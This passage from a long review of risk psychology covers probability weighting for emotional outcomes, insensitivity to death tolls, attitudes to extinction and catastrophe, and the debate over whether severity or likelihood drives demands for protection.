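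That result came from two groups of only 20 people, in which 14 and 7 people preferred the kiss. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment as one of 28 published findings it re-tested in samples from 36 countries and territories, with the methods fixed in advance. Among 7,218 people, 47% preferred the kiss when the chance of getting it was 1%, and 51% when it was certain. The difference was tiny and in the opposite direction to the original.

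The replication is strong evidence against the kiss result, but it did not include the shock study. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, lists Klein and colleagues' study as the only replication of the 2001 paper. The shock result has therefore been neither retested nor refuted, although it comes from the same paper as an effect that disappeared in a sample 180 times larger. Feelings about pleasant outcomes like the kiss may also work differently from feelings about painful ones like the shock.

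### A more curved weighting function or no weighting at all

If people respond less to probability when outcomes stir strong feeling, they might be weighing it more crudely or ignoring it. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, modelled both possibilities and tested the two models on the same choices.

In prospect theory, an option that causes a loss x with probability p has the value

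V = −x^α × w(p), where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here α sets how strongly people respond to the size of the loss. In the weighting function, a lower γ makes the curve flatter in the middle and steeper at the ends, and a higher δ raises the whole curve, which gives the bad outcome more weight at every probability.

The alternative is the minimax rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

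V = −x

Pachur and colleagues give the example of someone who would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so a person who compares expected losses takes drug B. A person who follows the minimax rule takes drug A because fever is the less bad side effect, and would still take it if the chance of fever were 90%.

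As γ approaches zero, w(p) approaches δ/(δ + 1) for every probability between 0 and 1. At that limit the weighting curve is flat, so prospect theory ranks two risky options by their losses alone, as minimax does. To tell the models apart, researchers need to test probabilities near 0 and 1, because any curve that is not flat is steepest there.

The best way to reassure people depends on which model is right. If people give small probabilities too much weight, it might help to draw their attention away from the probabilities, as Pachur and colleagues point out, but if people ignore probabilities altogether, it would help to draw their attention towards them.

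### Choosing between side effects

Pachur and colleagues compared people's choices about money with their choices about something more emotional. Students first stated how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as fatigue, depression or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect. They also chose between pairs of gambles with the same probabilities, where the amount they had stated replaced each side effect. Someone who weighed probabilities the same way in both parts would make matching choices.

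In the first study, 40 students switched preferences between the money and side-effect versions of a problem 46% of the time. They chose the option with the smaller expected loss in 61% of the money problems, but in only 49% of the side-effect problems. A third study with 96 students produced similar results. Pachur and colleagues call this difference the affect gap. Some of the switching must be ordinary inconsistency, but that alone would not explain why the switches tended to go in one direction. When a student switched and expected value and minimax (choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome) favoured different options, the choices followed expected value for money and minimax for side effects 86% of the time.

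The third study also hid the information behind boxes that students had to click to open. In problems about money, they opened probability boxes and outcome boxes equally often, about 5.5 times each per problem. In problems about side effects, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times and probability boxes 4.0 times. This supports the idea that probabilities mattered less for side effects, but the students were far from ignoring them. A person who strictly followed minimax would have no reason to open a probability box, yet even the students whose choices best fitted minimax opened them more than four times per problem.

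In the first and third studies, minimax best described the side-effect choices of 45% and 76% of students. But it was compared with a plain expected-value rule, which does not include a curved weighting function. When Pachur and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and compared minimax with prospect theory, the two described side-effect choices almost equally well. The fitted γ was 0.001, at or very near the lowest value the researchers allowed, which made prospect theory very similar to minimax.

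Suter and colleagues then ran a sharper comparison with 82 students at the University of Basel. Each student made 44 choices of each kind, enough to fit the models to each student separately, with probabilities from about 0.3% to 98%. In 40 of the 44 side-effect problems, they designed the options so that the two models would usually predict different choices. They also showed 40 of the students their own money value beside each side effect, to test the objection that people cannot multiply a side effect by its probability unless the side effect has a number. The table gives the share of students whose choices each model described best.

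| Choices | Prospect theory | Minimax | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money (42 students) | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Side effects alone (same 42) | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| Money (other 40 students) | 92.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Side effects with money values (same 40) | 32.5% | 22.5% | 45% |

Adding the money values, which gave students numbers to multiply, made no significant difference to their choices about side effects. This counts against McGraw and colleagues' explanation.

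The table gives less support to minimax. Across both groups, minimax best described how 22 of the 82 students chose between side effects. Prospect theory did best for 25, and neither model beat guessing for the other 35.

The high share of students whom neither model fitted partly reflects how the researchers scored the models. Lower scores were better, and each adjustable number added a penalty of ln(44), or about 3.8 points. Prospect theory had four, which added 15 points to its score, while guessing had no penalty and scored 61. For the 42 students who saw side effects alone, prospect theory averaged about 59 on side effects after the penalty, barely better than guessing, and about 40 on money.

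Suter and colleagues suggest that some students may have been guessing, using another strategy, or giving unreliable money values. Unreliable values would affect the side-effect choices much more than the money gambles, where the amounts on the screen were exact. The median stated value for avoiding a week of memory loss was 100 francs, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 21 to 15,000.

Suter and colleagues also tried a model that blends feeling and calculation, which Mukherjee had proposed in 2010. With m as the share given to feeling and c as a scaling constant, the value of an option is

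V = m × (average of the outcomes, each raised to the power α) + (1 − m) × c × (expected value)

The feeling part depends on what could happen and ignores how likely it is. The average m was higher for side effects (0.44) than for money (0.20), as the theory predicts. But adding this model did not reduce the number of students whom no model fitted.

Prospect theory's average settings show how different the weights might be. Putting them into the formula for the 42 students who saw side effects alone gives:

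| Probability | Weight for a money loss (γ = 0.49, δ = 1.72) | Weight for a side effect (γ = 0.34, δ = 5.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

On average, people give a 1% chance of a side effect more than half the weight they give a certain one. Most of the difference comes from δ, which raises the weighting curve most at small probabilities. These averages combine very different people, including some whose choices fit minimax better, so they only loosely describe a typical person's curve. Still, the pattern resembles the result of the shock study, where strong feeling mainly raised the amount people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock.

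### Pleasant outcomes, numeracy and time pressure

The weighting curve does not seem to become more curved for pleasant outcomes. In their second study, Pachur and colleagues replaced side effects with hotel amenities such as a sea view or a massage. The 80 students still made different choices about amenities than about money, but the fitted γ was about the same (0.62 for amenities and 0.60 for money). Prospect theory also fitted the pooled choices about amenities better than a rule based only on the best outcome. These results are consistent with the failed replication of the film-star kiss finding.

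Skill with numbers may affect the gap, but the evidence is limited. Suter and colleagues cite a 2014 study of affect and numeracy by Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero as further evidence that people's probability weighting is more curved for affect-rich outcomes. Sunstein noted that his law students, whom he considered relatively sophisticated, responded to probability far more than the people in the chemical plant experiments. The students' payments still rose only about twofold for a tenfold increase in risk.

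One explanation for the affect gap is that strong feelings use up mental capacity, so people fall back on a simpler rule. Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested this in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* with 153 students in Belgium. They told about half to choose as fast as possible and the others to take their time. If limited capacity caused the gap, time pressure should have widened it. But the difference in strategies between choices about side effects and choices about money stayed about the same, and the differences in decision quality and risk aversion shrank slightly. Philips and colleagues concluded that limited capacity does not drive the gap.

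Most research on the gap has used students, but Frank and Pachur (2023), in *Medical Versus Financial Risky Decision Making in Older and Younger Adults*, ran a preregistered study with 100 people aged 65 to 80 and 100 aged 18 to 29. Philips and colleagues cite it as an example of people taking fewer risks with side effects than with matching sums of money. According to Suter and colleagues, a brain-imaging study with the same design, *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* (2015), also fits the idea that people attend less to probability when outcomes are affect-rich. Pachur co-authored all these studies, and they use nearly the same task, so a study by an independent team using a different task would add more than another repetition.

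### From side effects to disasters

The affect gap for unpleasant outcomes is the best-supported finding here. People's choices between side effects follow the probabilities less closely than their choices between monetary losses they consider equally bad. The claim that strong feeling makes people ignore probability altogether has much weaker support. In the strictest test, minimax, a rule that ignores probability, best described only about a quarter of students.

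None of these choice studies measured fear itself. Suter and colleagues asked how "upset" people would be, using the German phrase *sich ärgern*, whose meaning ranges from upset to annoyed. In a separate check, that rating correlated strongly with a combined score for seven basic emotions, so it probably reflects unpleasant feeling in general. They also found that γ was lower for large losses of money (median 200 francs) than for small ones (median 15 francs), at 0.23 against 0.42. They attribute this to the stronger feelings that large losses provoke, but the size of the losses could explain it equally well.

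The outcomes were also hypothetical and mostly mild, and the probabilities were far higher than those of a dam collapse. At 1 in 100,000 and below, people often respond so little to probability that fear can hardly reduce the response further. The vivid wording in the arsenic experiments may have had a different effect. At 1 in 1,000,000 it raised the mean payment from $71 to $133 at Chicago and from $59 to $211 at Harvard, but at 1 in 100,000 it raised the mean only from $194 to $241 at Chicago and from $241 to $250 at Harvard.

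A threshold could produce this pattern. Some students who read the plain wording may have dismissed the smaller risk, as a quarter of the students did with a 1% risk in the poker chip experiment, and the gruesome description may have made students less likely to do so. Fear would then mainly affect whether people consider a tiny risk at all. Those who did would pay about as much to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as one of 1 in 100,000. Comparing the share of students who ticked $0 under each wording would test this, but Sunstein and Zeckhauser published only means and medians.

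## How people respond to the number of deaths

In nearly every study of how people judge the size of a disaster, concern grows more slowly than the number of deaths. How much more slowly depends on what else people are shown, and especially on whether they see one death toll or several.

### Paying to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds

The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, and officials wanted compensation for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Because no market sets a price for such harm, economists expected to rely on contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people what they would pay to prevent it. Exxon hired a research team to examine whether these surveys give accurate answers.

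For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues recruited 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Participants read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and that regulations could require nets over the ponds, which would raise prices. The questionnaires were identical except for the number of birds the nets would save each year, which was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

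| Birds saved per year | Mean payment | Median payment | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

A hundredfold rise in the number of birds raised the mean payment by a tenth, which gives a b of about 0.02. Taken literally, the payments imply that a household valued each bird at 4 cents when 2,000 were at stake and at 0.04 cents when 200,000 were. Models that adjusted for respondents' age, hunting and attitudes gave a b of 0.04 or 0.09, depending on the form of the model. The sampling error in the raw means is small enough to rule out a b much above 0.1.

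Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion survey on oil spills also failed it, as people offered no more for protection against all spills than against small ones alone.

The Exxon team concluded that these surveys could not measure damages. Defenders of the method concede that answers are sometimes insensitive to the size of the harm, but there is disagreement over whether careful design can generally prevent this. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* cites more than 30 tests with separate groups, besides those by Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kevin Boyle, a member of the Exxon team, says the company put no pressure on them. His own reservation is that each respondent saw only one number of birds, while shoppers normally see the alternatives side by side, so the survey demanded more of people than a market does.

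The dollar amounts also depend on how the question is asked. In the oil-spill survey, 34% of the people asked yes or no whether they would pay $1,000 agreed, but only 3% of those who wrote down their own figure wrote $1,000 or more. Some people in the bird survey may have been naming a decent contribution to a good cause, such as $25, whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. If so, b near zero is weak evidence of how much they value a bird, though it does show that the stated number of birds hardly influenced their answers.

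### Saving the same lives in a larger tragedy

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues studied human lives, and varied the size of the tragedy while keeping the number of people saved the same. They expected a life to seem less valuable when many others are also at risk, an effect they call psychophysical numbing. If the badness of N deaths grows as N^b, the value of saving n people out of N is

N^b − (N − n)^b

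With b = 1, the value of saving n lives is n, whatever the size of the tragedy. With b = 0.32, the exponent from the ratings of wars, cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 is worth about 18 times as much as cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000.

In the first experiment, 54 students compared government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students never saw these two together. On a scale from −6 to +6, they preferred the small-camp programme to road or jobs programmes by an average of 0.45. They rated the large-camp programme slightly worse than those alternatives, at −0.20. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, and 42% had no preference.

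In the second experiment, students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. They rated the benefit of sending it at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would send it to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large one 59%. These figures exclude the 17% of students who mistakenly thought the plane would save many more lives in the small camps.

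Students marked the plane down for large camps by about the same amount whether the camps had received little water or already had most of what they needed. A fear of riots or reinfection in a crowded camp could have justified these answers, but students with that fear should have marked the plane down most for the large camps that had received little water.

A third experiment allows a rough estimate of b. In it, 165 students imagined running a medical charity and stated how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. Of these students, 28% gave the same answer for every disease, as b = 1 implies. Another 65% wanted more lives saved for deadlier diseases. Their median answers were 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, 60,000 for one that killed 160,000, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. If these students thought all three treatments equally worthwhile,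 the formula above fits their answers with a b of about 0.25.

### What replicated

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in *Numbing or sensitization?*. FORRT's replication atlas lists three failed replications of the first experiment. All three found the opposite of numbing, "psychophysical sensitization", in which people valued the same number of saved lives more when more people were at risk. The atlas grades the overall outcome as mixed and lists no failure for the second experiment, which suggests that the numbing in the water-plane study replicated.

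The two experiments may have had different results because only the second gave students percentages. The first gave the number of refugees saved and the size of the camp, and left students to work out the proportion. In the second, the plane would raise the share of water needs met from 5% to 50% in a small camp, but only from 5% to 7% in a large one. Numbing may therefore depend on a percentage that makes the help look small. Without one, a bigger camp may just look needier. The original effect was also small, at 0.65 points on a 13-point scale, and came from 54 students.

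Slovic (2024) still holds in *Valuing life* that people value a life less when it is one of many in a tragedy. The replications make this claim harder to defend as a general law, but the evidence that people respond weakly to the number of deaths itself doesn't depend on the refugee-camp experiment.

### Why seeing several sizes together helps

The students in the charity experiment also ranked three treatments shown side by side. The first would cut deaths from 15,000 to 5,000, the second from 160,000 to 145,000, and the third from 290,000 to 270,000. Most students ranked them by the number of lives saved, and about 16% by the proportion saved. Yet shortly before, when each disease had its own page, about two thirds of the same students had required treatments for deadlier diseases to save more lives.

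A figure like 15,000 lives is hard to evaluate alone, so people judge it by other available cues, such as the proportion of victims it represents. Next to 10,000 and 20,000, it is the middle option. The comparison also reminds people of the principle, which most accept, that a life counts the same wherever it is saved. In the refugee experiment, 22 students said that the size of the camp made no difference. But when they could compare the two camps only indirectly, they still rated the small-camp programme higher (0.93 to 0.41), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

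Seeing several sizes side by side restores the right order, but people may still not respond in proportion. A ranking shows only the order, so a student who thought saving 20,000 lives barely better than saving 10,000 would give the same answer as one who thought it twice as good. The side-by-side page also differed from the earlier pages in more than layout, because it stated how many lives each treatment would save, while they had drawn attention to how many people each disease killed. Students in the water-plane experiment showed strong numbing even though each of them judged both small and large camps, on separate pages of one booklet.

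Economists have moved towards surveys in which people choose among options that differ in size. Boyle cites a comparison by Foster and Mourato in which people's answers to such a survey were more sensitive to size than their answers to one that asked about a single option. He also cites evidence that the newer surveys may overstate what people would really pay by more than the older ones do.

Another explanation for the flattening curve, described in an article from the British Academy, is a model in which people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Because most fatal events kill very few people, going from 2 deaths to 20 moves an event past many others, while going from 20,000 to 200,000 moves it past hardly any. The model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country unused to mass deaths, such as the United Kingdom. In 2009,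 Olivola and Sagara tested part of this idea by showing people sets of death tolls with different distributions before they chose between life-saving programmes, and found that this changed their choices.

### Is human extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Although he expected most people to disagree, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also end humanity's possible future.

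Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* on 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students. They used a slightly altered version of Parfit's three outcomes, according to Schubert's 2018 talk about the project, *Psychology of existential risk*. People thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but, as Parfit predicted, most did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors who could recover.

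The exponent b can't explain this result, though it may look like an extreme case of magnitude neglect. Among people alive today, the war that kills 99% causes 99 times as many deaths as going from 99% to extinction. Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today should therefore agree with the public, whether their b is 0.3 or 1. For the last 1% of deaths to outweigh the rest, b would have to be about 69.

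A person can be very insensitive to numbers and still find extinction uniquely bad, provided they count future lives. Suppose someone has a b of only 0.32 and thinks extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, in addition to killing 8 billion people. Extinction then seems nearly five times as bad to them as the war that kills 99%, so the step from that war to extinction seems worse than the war itself.

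Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate death and suffering when they judge extinction. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species instead of humans, when it involved less direct harm, and when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. People also judged it uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future, which shows that many people care how good the future would be and do not assume, unprompted, that it would be good.

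### One large accident or many small ones

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers began to argue that society accepts everyday dangers but fears disasters out of proportion to their death tolls. Some safety rules now incorporate this catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies that asked people to choose between such risks on society's behalf. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show the reverse, a preference for risking one large accident over smaller ones with the same expected number of deaths. Three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

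For *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people a similar question about the London Underground in 1995. Only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

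In 2010 Rheinberger asked people to choose between road safety options that differed in the number of accidents and the deaths in each. From their choices he estimated the exponent b at 0.84, so an accident that kills six people counts about as much as four and a half accidents that kill one each.

Studies that hold expected deaths constant can measure only the difference between b and a, as with the two dams. Someone who would rather prevent the frequent small accidents has b lower than a, and since a is rarely above 1 in lay judgements, their b is almost certainly below 1. Someone who would rather prevent the rare large accident has b higher than a, but possibly only because they ignore the probability.

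The clearest lay evidence of catastrophe aversion comes from a study of nuclear and fossil-fuel power by Itaoka and colleagues (2006). Rheinberger and Treich explain that its respondents focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill and not on its probability. That could be probability neglect with a b well below 1. Large accidents may also alarm people because they signal more to come. After the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, people living near a nuclear plant in China became more concerned because they thought an accident there was much more likely than they had before.

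The other two results that suggest aversion are weak evidence about the public. One comes from 22 senior French administrators, some of them responsible for local safety. In the other, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked whether society should sacrifice one person to save 99 others or let each of the 100 face a 1 in 100 chance of death. People chose the sacrifice by 100 to 18, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

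Wording can also reverse people's preference between a certain outcome and a gamble. Tversky and Kahneman described an outbreak that would kill 600 people. When the options were described as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. When the same options were described as deaths, 78% chose a gamble with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die over 400 certain deaths. When Druckman (2001) mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

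People who prefer the risk of a large accident may not be numb to its size. In another of Keller and Sarin's problems, a health officer had too little serum for 100 islanders. Giving everyone a weak dose would leave each with a 10% chance of dying. Giving half of them a strong dose would leave that half with a 5% chance and the rest with a 15% chance. All but one of 53 people chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, because equal doses spread the possible death toll slightly more widely. But the standard deviation is 3.0 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small to notice. People were surely choosing the fairer option, and their choices almost perfectly matched their answers when Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer. Respondents in Rheinberger's study explained their choices by saying that a planner is to blame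 for a series of small accidents, while a rare large one is bad luck.

### When b falls below 1

The studies that allow an estimate of b for the number of deaths fall into a rough order:

| Judgement | Numbers involved | b |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to save birds, one number per person | 2,000 to 200,000 birds | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Lives a treatment must save, among the 65% who asked more of treatments for deadlier diseases | 15,000 to 290,000 deaths a year | about 0.25 |
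| Size of a war, from its total deaths | war death tolls | 0.32 |
| Road safety options, compared directly | 1 to 6 deaths | 0.84 |
| Size of a war, from its deaths per day | the same wars | 0.99 |

Sensitivity is lowest when people see one large number with nothing to compare it with. It comes close to 1 when the numbers are small or people can compare the options directly. The war ratings suggest that the size of the figure itself matters, because the same deaths gave a much higher b when presented as a daily rate than as a total. The bird survey's position in the table shows little about human deaths, because the survey differs from the others in many ways, including the species and the use of money.

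None of the lay estimates is above 1. The results that might suggest otherwise come either from questions about nuclear power, where probability neglect would produce the same answers, or from questions worded in terms of lives saved. Most of the accident studies involve fewer than 1,000 people at risk. One exception is a ranking exercise that Sunstein reported in 2007, in which the possible death tolls ranged from 2,000 to 200 million. Rheinberger and Treich classify it, too, as showing that people accept catastrophe.

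## Whether severity or likelihood drives lay demands for protection

Most of the estimates of a and b so far come from experiments that stated a probability or a death toll and measured how much people's answers changed with it. In the late 1990s the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg instead asked people to rate how likely various harms were, how bad they would be, how large the "risk" was and how strongly they wanted it reduced, then checked which of the first three ratings predicted the fourth. He concluded that people's demands for risk reduction depend on severity and hardly at all on likelihood. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who had led much of the earlier research on public views of risk, thought the design of Sjöberg's studies had produced this result.

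### Sjöberg's two studies

Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that people want the largest perceived risks reduced the most, but Sjöberg pointed out that few had checked. In his first study, people rated a mixture of everyday troubles and potentially fatal hazards. Their ratings of "risk" followed mainly the probability of harm, so catching a cold could rate as high as getting AIDS. Their demand for mitigation followed mainly how severe the consequences would be if the harm occurred.

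The second study repeated the exercise with home insurance customers and found the same pattern. Attitudes to insurance and to protective action were also associated with severity.

Probability neglect would produce these results, but so would correctly multiplying probability by severity. Suppose someone thinks they have a 1 in 2 chance of catching a cold this year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of contracting HIV that leads to AIDS, and regards AIDS as a million times worse than a cold. If they take "risk" to mean probability, they will rate the risk of a cold as 5,000 times that of AIDS. But by their own figures AIDS carries 200 times the expected harm, so they will want far more done about it. Their "risk" ratings follow probability and their demand for mitigation follows severity, even though their a and b both equal 1.

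Sjöberg found that demands for protection were more closely related to severity than to likelihood. This happens because severity varies much more than probability in a list that runs from colds to fatal illnesses, so the finding fits probability neglect without demonstrating it. A better test would compare hazards that are equally bad but differ in how likely they are.

### Slovic's objections

Slovic replied later in 1999. He argued that in the first study Sjöberg had asked about the risk of particular outcomes, some of them trivial, which led people to think of risk as the probability of those outcomes. The wording does invite that reading, since "the risk of catching a cold" normally means the chance of catching one, whereas a question about how risky smoking is also lets people consider the harm it does.

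This objection weakens Sjöberg's claim that perceived risk poorly predicts what people want done, because he may not have measured perceived risk in the usual sense. It does little to support the view that probability drives demand for protection, because if the "risk" ratings were really ratings of probability, the study still found that demand for mitigation did not follow them.

Slovic raised a more serious objection to the insurance study. The customers surveyed had judged insurance against fairly probable losses, so the study could not test whether people start to want insurance only once the probability of a loss passes some threshold. If every loss in a survey lies above the threshold, probability will seem not to matter, even if it decides whether people insure against rarer losses, as it did for some students in the poker chip experiment. The study also surveyed only existing customers,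 so it would have missed anyone who had not insured at all because they thought the danger was low.

Slovic also cited a large literature in which both severity and likelihood matter and perceived risk strongly predicts the desire for risk reduction. He thought it would be unwise to discard perceived risk because of Sjöberg's results.

### Sjöberg's answer

In *Consequences matter, 'risk' is marginal*, Sjöberg (2000) called most of the references Slovic had cited misleading or irrelevant, and reported two new studies. This time people judged the riskiness of certain activities as well as the risk of the unwanted events those activities could cause. Demand for mitigation again depended more on the seriousness of the consequences than on the probability of the events, their "risk" or the riskiness of the activity.

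Including activities is a fair response to Slovic's point about wording, since respondents can't easily read "how risky is this activity?" as a question about the probability of one outcome. But it doesn't deal with the threshold, and it still relies on comparing ratings across different hazards.

For another survey, *Upplevelser av Hot och Kriser* ("Experiences of Threats and Crises"; Sjöberg, 2001), he sent a questionnaire about threats to society to 250 Swedes, of whom 61% answered. They thought a military attack on Sweden quite improbable, but considered it no less important to guard against, because they expected the consequences of an attack or occupation to be very bad. Someone who carefully multiplied probability by severity could reach the same conclusion, if an invasion is bad enough.

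In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002), Sjöberg described the effect more narrowly, writing that severity matters most and that probability does not matter "beyond a certain, quite low, threshold value". Both men now allowed for a threshold, so the remaining dispute is whether people who accept that a disaster is possible care how probable it is. Sjöberg compared this indifference to probability to the attitude of some opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s, who considered any risk undesirable, however small.

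He also reported that people who define "risk" mainly by its consequences tend to rate risks as larger than people who stress probability do, so the word's ambiguity may account for some of the variation between respondents.

Sjöberg later defended severity against explanations based on emotion as well. He argued that if "affect" keeps its ordinary meaning of emotion, the evidence that emotion is the main force in risk perception is weak. In his view, people can judge an outcome severe without feeling much, although thinking about a severe accident may stir feeling. He disliked the picture of an irrational, emotional public and worried about its effect on policy.

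Ratings alone can't show whether severity itself drives demands for protection, because someone who rates radiation poisoning as very severe may be reporting a calm judgement, a feeling or both. The side-effect experiments are better evidence, because students paid less attention to probability when choosing between side effects than between sums of money they considered equally bad. Since severity was the same in both versions, something else about the side effects must have mattered.

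### Worry and everyday precautions

Other studies found a much larger role for probability. For *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000) sent a questionnaire to members of the Society for Risk Analysis and received 122 replies. Another 150 non-experts answered a similar one on the web. Respondents answered questions about how bad each risk was, how many people it affected, how probable it was for them and for others, how much it worried them, and what priority they gave to action by themselves and by government.

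People who wanted more action were mostly people who worried more, and their worry depended heavily on how probable they thought the risks were. Baron and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared one person's answers across risks, which suggests that it doesn't only reflect anxious respondents marking everything high. A second study of 91 non-experts, 42 of them interviewed, repeated the main findings. All the answers were self-reported, so the studies can't establish whether worry makes people want action or wanting action makes them report worry.

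Perceived probability also predicted protective behaviour better than perceived severity in a survey of Americans during the first week of the Covid-19 pandemic, reported in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*. People who thought themselves more likely to catch the virus reported more hand washing (a standardised coefficient of 0.17) and more social distancing (0.20). In both cases, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived probability went with a modest rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the behaviour. Expected severity of the illness did not predict hand washing (−0.03).

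Transport is another exception. In *The role of risk perception and other risk-related judgements in transportation mode*, Rundmo, Nordfjærn and colleagues (2011) found that people who mostly used different means of transport did not differ significantly in their judgements of severity. They warned that conclusions about severity from research on demand for risk reduction may be misleading when applied to how people choose to travel.

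These results need not contradict Sjöberg's. Someone deciding whether to wash their hands considers how likely they are to catch one disease, whereas someone rating what should be done about a list of hazards has to compare colds with wars, which differ most obviously in severity.

### Adding or multiplying

Whether people multiply severity by probability matters most for rare catastrophes. Suppose two people rate severity from 0 to 10 and mark probability on a line from 0 to 100%. One multiplies the two, and the other converts the probability to a 0 to 10 scale and averages them. If the chance of a catastrophe with a severity of 10 falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the multiplier's answer falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the averager's falls only from 5.005 to 5.00005. The averager would also give an impossible catastrophe a 5. Someone who adds or averages will therefore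 show almost complete probability neglect for rare disasters, even while giving probability and severity equal weight.

According to *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents* (Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues, 2016), researchers on health behaviour first theorised that people multiply how vulnerable they feel by how severe the threat is, but later switched to adding the two because the data did not firmly support multiplication. Many of the studies, however, could hardly have detected multiplication. They used agree–disagree scales, which have no true zero, so the scores cannot sensibly be multiplied, or they asked each person about only one or a few hazards. Some measured the intention to take precautions, which also depends on what the precautions cost and how well they work.

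Sommestad and colleagues found one earlier study, by Weinstein (2000), that avoided these problems. Twelve people gave priorities and hypothetical insurance values to 201 health risks, then rated the probability and severity of each one to two weeks later. The product of probability and severity explained about 90% as much of the variation as a fuller model that also included each factor separately. This multiplicative pattern was especially clear for events of low probability and high severity.

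Sommestad and colleagues adapted the method to computer security. Ten researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated the probability and severity of 105 possible incidents, such as the theft of a scientist's USB stick. One to two weeks later, they rated how much priority each incident deserved and stated what they would pay to insure against it. Adding probability and severity explained 54.0% of the variation in one measure of risk and 38.4% in the other. Including the product of probability and severity raised these figures by only 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points. The raters were not lay people, and half of them specialised in information security, but the specialists were no more inclined than the others to multiply probability by severity.

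The two sets of percentages conflict less than they seem to. If probability and severity ratings are independent and spread evenly over their scales, a sum explains 6/7, or 86%, of the variation in the answers of someone who multiplies perfectly, and a product explains the same share for someone who only adds. Weinstein's 90% is therefore close to what twelve people who only added might have produced.

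The Swedish increases also look less negligible. Multiplying probability by severity exactly would have added about 8 points to the first measure and 6 to the second, and the security researchers' increases were roughly a fifth and two fifths of those amounts.

These benchmarks change if most ratings cluster near zero, because sums and products then differ more. That may have happened in Weinstein's study, where adding the product improved the additive model by 35 points for one respondent and 2 for another. If so, his 90% is better evidence of multiplication. The difference between those two respondents may be more useful, since it suggests that some people multiply and others mostly add, in which case an average describes neither group.

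### How severity can raise the believed probability

The severity of an event may also affect how likely people think it is. If so, a strong demand for protection against a terrible hazard could be a normal response to an overestimated probability.

Weber and Hilton (1990) found that people translated phrases such as "slight chance" into different numbers for different medical conditions. The numbers depended on how common the condition was and tended to be higher for more severe conditions. A patient may reasonably suspect that a doctor who mentions a slight chance of something dreadful is softening the news. Because verbal phrases allow such inferences, this result does not establish that severity distorts a probability people can see for themselves.

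Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, removed most of the ambiguity by showing people the probability as a grid of coloured cells and asking them to estimate the chance of picking a given colour at random. People gave higher estimates when the colour stood for something extremely bad than when it stood for something more neutral, provided that somebody could control the event.

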